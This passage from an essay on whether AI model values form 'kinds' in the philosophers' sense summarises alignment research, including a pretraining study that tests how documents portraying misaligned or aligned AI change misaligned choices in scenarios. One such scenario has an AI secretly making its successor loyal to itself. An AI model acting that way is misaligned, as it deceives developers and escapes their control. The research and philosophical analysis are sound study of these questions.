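| A set of weights | During training | The weights stay fixed between runs, but the same weights can produce characters with opposite values |
| A persona | When prompts or training data change | Unclear, because a persona can change from one model to the next |
| A conversation | Immediately | Not always, as Llama's drift with a distressed user showed |

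Calling a model's values stable because its weights are fixed describes the weights. Predicting how the model will treat the next user requires a separate claim about how it behaves across conversations. The comparison with human kinds seems most promising for personas, because they have traits that occur together, they can last longer than any one conversation, and people write about them.

Developers can also rewrite a model's grouping of values directly. Spreading multiple personality took clinics, talk shows and years of therapy, and many psychiatrists resisted it. A developer can change a model's behaviour with a few thousand training examples or by adding a vector, and the model's tendency to return to its earlier behaviour appears weak.

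This alone doesn't prevent the grouping from being a kind. Breeders deliberately made dogs what they are, and we can still predict a great deal about the next golden retriever. But what we learn about the values of one version may not hold for the next if the developer changes the training data, so we also have to know what the developer did.

### Do models loop?

Human values come from culture as well as bodily needs. Graham and colleagues describe culture as editing the mind's first draft, and children learn much of what loyalty requires from stories and from adults who correct them. A defender of the comparison can therefore say that the model lacks only one of several sources of human values. The objection still partly holds, because a child brings hunger, pain and attachments to those lessons and can object when one seems unfair. Pretraining text doesn't change in response to the model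 learning from it.

The next model's training text can change, though, which may produce something like looping. People write about how AI systems behave, developers train new systems on that writing, and the new systems may then behave as the text describes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. One model saw ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, such as villainous computers in science fiction, which removed about 9% of the web text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

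They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. The first set of scenarios drew on articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents depicted situations like those in this set. The second set drew on textbooks, and no synthetic documents were written for it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

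| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the positive documents is large, and it carried over to scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that stories about bad AI produce bad AI is much weaker. Adding such stories raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points on the article scenarios and had no effect on the textbook ones. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51% could mean the model had no preference. Filtering lowered the rate more, but it removed neutral and positive discussion of AI along with the negative, so we can't tell which removal made the difference.

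The advantage of the positive documents persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action in 9% of article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. But after the same post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary model, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. They had the resources for only one random seed per model, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. Choices between two written options may also predict little about what a more capable system does when it can act.

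The experiment covers only the first of Khalidi's two arcs, from description to behaviour. To test the whole loop, researchers could train a model, have people describe how it behaves, add their descriptions to the next model's training data, and repeat this several times. A control series would learn from descriptions of an unrelated model. If the first series moved steadily away from the control, the loop would be amplifying the behaviour. If researchers altered one model in the first series and its successors returned to the earlier behaviour, the loop would be stabilising it.

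Tice and colleagues found that such a loop might need little text. In one variant, they added the positive documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen ten times as many of these documents throughout training.

Developers can also create a loop on purpose by writing a constitution, a document of principles a model should follow, and using it in training. Tice and colleagues did not study this method. All five of Hacking's elements have counterparts here. The constitution describes a kind of assistant, the models are members of that kind, companies are the institutions, and researchers supply both the expertise and the beliefs about how the models behave. But psychiatrists thought they were describing their patients as they were, while a constitution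 describes how a model should be, so if a model departs from it, the developer can retrain the model instead of revising the text.

A developer who did this consistently would be part of a homeostatic mechanism, much as breeders help keep the traits of a golden retriever together. Boyd's account allows this because some of the mechanisms that hold a species together, such as selection pressures, lie outside the animal. Tsou would say that such a mechanism explains why the traits stay together but is too general to support specific predictions, which also require the members to share intrinsic properties. A model's activations could provide these properties if researchers can show that the same ones recur from version to version. The mechanism would still differ from the human one, and it would last only as long as the developer kept testing and retraining.

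### Who chooses the values

Even a stable grouping may be the wrong one to use. In *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, Brigandt argues that philosophers should study any kind together with the aims that lead people to refer to it, including ethical and political aims. These aims help determine where a kind's boundaries should be, and different aims can favour different boundaries. He thinks the relevant aims in psychiatry may have to include those of the people diagnosed. He would stop using the term "natural kind", because it makes classifications that depend on social processes look unchangeable and hides people's responsibility for them.

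The choice of a value direction can depend on what it will be used for. A researcher who studies how people write about loyalty may want a single broad category. A company that adjusts an assistant for its users may have to separate loyalty to family from loyalty to an employer, because an assistant that confuses them could give an employee harmful advice about reporting a crime. Researchers can use the activations to check whether a model distinguishes the two, but not to determine whether an assistant ought to treat them differently or who should decide.

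In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most of the papers don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead. They argue that this can reduce complex, culturally situated ideas to choices between two options, and that researchers rarely consult the disciplines that have long studied values.

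Work based on Schwartz's theory or Moral Foundations Theory is less open to the first criticism, because both theories define what they are about. But either theory can still miss what a value means in people's lives. Preferences are also useful evidence, although Dana's choice to protect her relatives could have several explanations, and it is a mistake to treat the choice as the value itself.

Ahmed and colleagues also worry that synthetic data and language models acting as judges will leave people with fewer ways to contest the values developers build into models. *BACH-V* shows how this could happen, because GPT-4o supplied both the sentences about patriotism and the relevance scores. If developers used the resulting direction to change an assistant, patriots would have had no part in defining patriotism. In Hacking's cases, the people in a category could at least change it by refusing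 to fit. Asking human raters to check the texts would help, but raters who can only accept or reject a label cannot point out that the list omits something they value.
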